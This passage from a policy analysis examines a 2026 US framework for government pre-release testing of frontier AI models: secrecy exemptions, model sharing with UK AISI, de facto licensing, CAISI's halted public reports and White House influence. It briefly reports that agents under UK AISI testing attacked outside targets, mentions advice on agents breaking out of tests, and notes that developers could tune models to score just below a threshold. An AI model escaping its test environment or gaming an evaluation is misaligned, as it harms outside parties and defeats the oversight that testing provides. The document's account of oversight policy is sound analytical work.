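For that document, the government relied on exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. American courts generally don't let agencies use the deliberations exemption to hide a policy they have adopted, so that exemption looks weak for a finished framework. Judges are much more reluctant to overrule a claim that something is classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that a White House spokesperson had earlier defended withholding even unclassified material, saying its status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

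### Sharing models with other governments

It is still unknown whether the framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. The June order doesn't mention this, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed it on 13 October among the points that could not be settled without the unpublished text.

Events in September suggest that the White House at least wanted American testing to come first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the reason was that Washington wanted to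 secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That fits the American official's account only if US agencies had seen Astra first.

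The White House had reversed the block by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the model's release, which is consistent with the reversal.

Testing in the US first makes sense because a model that can break into American systems should be kept secret until those systems are repaired. But each week of delay leaves less time for the public testers who have reported the most faults in these models. If UK AISI gets a model only after the American review, it may have a few days before the launch, or none.

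### Whether the framework is a licence

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does, in both the Lawfare article on open questions and the Center for American Progress article. He argues that the administration now sets the standard models must meet, decides who gets them early and determines when the public can have them. He also sees the restriction on Anthropic as an implicit threat, which made OpenAI's consent two weeks later voluntary in name only.

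Some critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was devising a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

The administration's defenders can point to section 3(c) and to the lack of any penalty for refusing. A White House spokeswoman, quoted by IAPP, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The order's exchange of early access for early warning could also appeal to a developer that faced no threat, since a wave of attacks using its model would badly harm it. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

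Neither of the summer's cases took place under the framework, which wasn't finished until 31 July, but they show that the Commerce Department can cut customers off from a model within a day. A company would therefore be unwise to treat the government's next request as optional. For the few developers of the most capable closed models, the arrangement works much like a licence, but without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that licensed industries normally get. It would look more voluntary if a company had declined a request without consequences, but no such case has become public.

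Letting officials use their discretion in secret also leaves room for favouritism. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that nobody could detect it. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

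War on the Rocks reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about competition. It recommends the kind of standing body that the June order was written to avoid, because each unpredictable pause in access to American models could push customers and governments towards Chinese ones.

Creating one would take a law, which the president could veto. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 to override a veto, along with Republican votes in the House.

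### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June, a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction, citing people familiar with the matter, and Hindustan Times republished the report. Testing continued internally. In May, the White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

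The same people describe a contest for control over evaluations. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and resented an order that seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. Sacks worried instead that an overzealous testing process could slow companies down, whoever ran it.

The White House gave no reason for the halt. Its spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The order provides for sharing assessments with researchers and doesn't require silence.

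The agencies' deadline passed on 1 August, but the reports did not resume. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November, ABC News still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The centre did publish its assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July, and it helped write the October advice on agents that break out of tests.

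Kimi K3 is a Chinese model. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A centre that publishes results only for foreign models gives readers a one-sided picture, even if every result is accurate.

UK AISI kept publishing reports on American models throughout 2026. It named the models, gave the number of runs, and reported its own failures, including the July incident in which agents under test attacked outside targets. Much of the independent public evidence about American frontier models therefore comes from a foreign government, which has access to them only while their developers, and now the White House, allow it.

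The British institute has no more legal power than CAISI, but it appears to have more influence at home. Transformer reports that the institute's work feeds into regulation and that it collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre. Publishing results probably helps, because ministers find it harder to ignore a result that journalists have already read.

### The case for and against secrecy

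Some secrecy is necessary. A published test question soon becomes useless, and a published jailbreak helps criminals until the developer blocks it. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could also adjust a model to score just below it.

Semafor's opinion article *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that because nobody can yet certify a model as safe, the framework's practical value is to give the US government a head start on new capabilities for attack and defence, which governments normally keep private.

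But the NSA has a conflict of interest. It both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer to exploit a flaw that a model has found rather than report it. The public can't judge how the agency balances those aims if the whole process is secret.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. According to Semafor, their letter says the government has a responsibility to share the parameters of its reviews. Outside checking also improves the tests. Benchmarks written by specialists have turned out to contain many errors, and there is no reason to expect fewer in a classified benchmark.

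There are good arguments for keeping test questions, working attacks and perhaps the exact threshold secret, but they don't apply to the rules of procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who decides, whether a company can appeal and whether it may show the model to an ally. The government already makes this distinction for software flaws. In 2017, it published the charter that agencies follow when they decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. The individual decisions remain classified, but anyone can read which agencies take part and what they have to consider.

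### Closeness to the White House

The dispute over independence intensified in the autumn, when CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously to the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News. The White House has not explained the arrangement.

Supporters of the arrangement argue, according to the same report, that closeness could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The summer's events support their argument, since the important decisions were made in the White House, mostly without CAISI's testers. Britain offers an encouraging example, because UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

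Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Officials could also exaggerate a finding about a company the president dislikes. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models, so even a sound technical reason would have looked suspicious.

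An informal arrangement is the worst way for a testing agency to work more closely with policymakers, because it leaves no record of who asked for a change to a report. Regular publication would remove much of the risk, since an adviser can't easily soften a result for the president if the full version comes out the same week. UK AISI's reports have provided that kind of check in Britain.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan Liu's proposal to have federally funded research centres assess models. This would separate the job of assessing a model from the decision about what to do with it. In June 2026, a written assessment from such a centre would have given officials technical evidence from people who weren't involved in the dispute with Anthropic. But no one would have had to follow that evidence, and the public probably couldn't have read it. The proposal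 would improve the advice officials get, but it wouldn't replace publishing results.

The administration is considering an arrangement that relies more on the companies. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, reportedly including how to handle incident reports (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Its recommendations are due in early 2027. Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). CAISI's results would then matter only as far as that organisation, or a law backing it, required companies to act on them.
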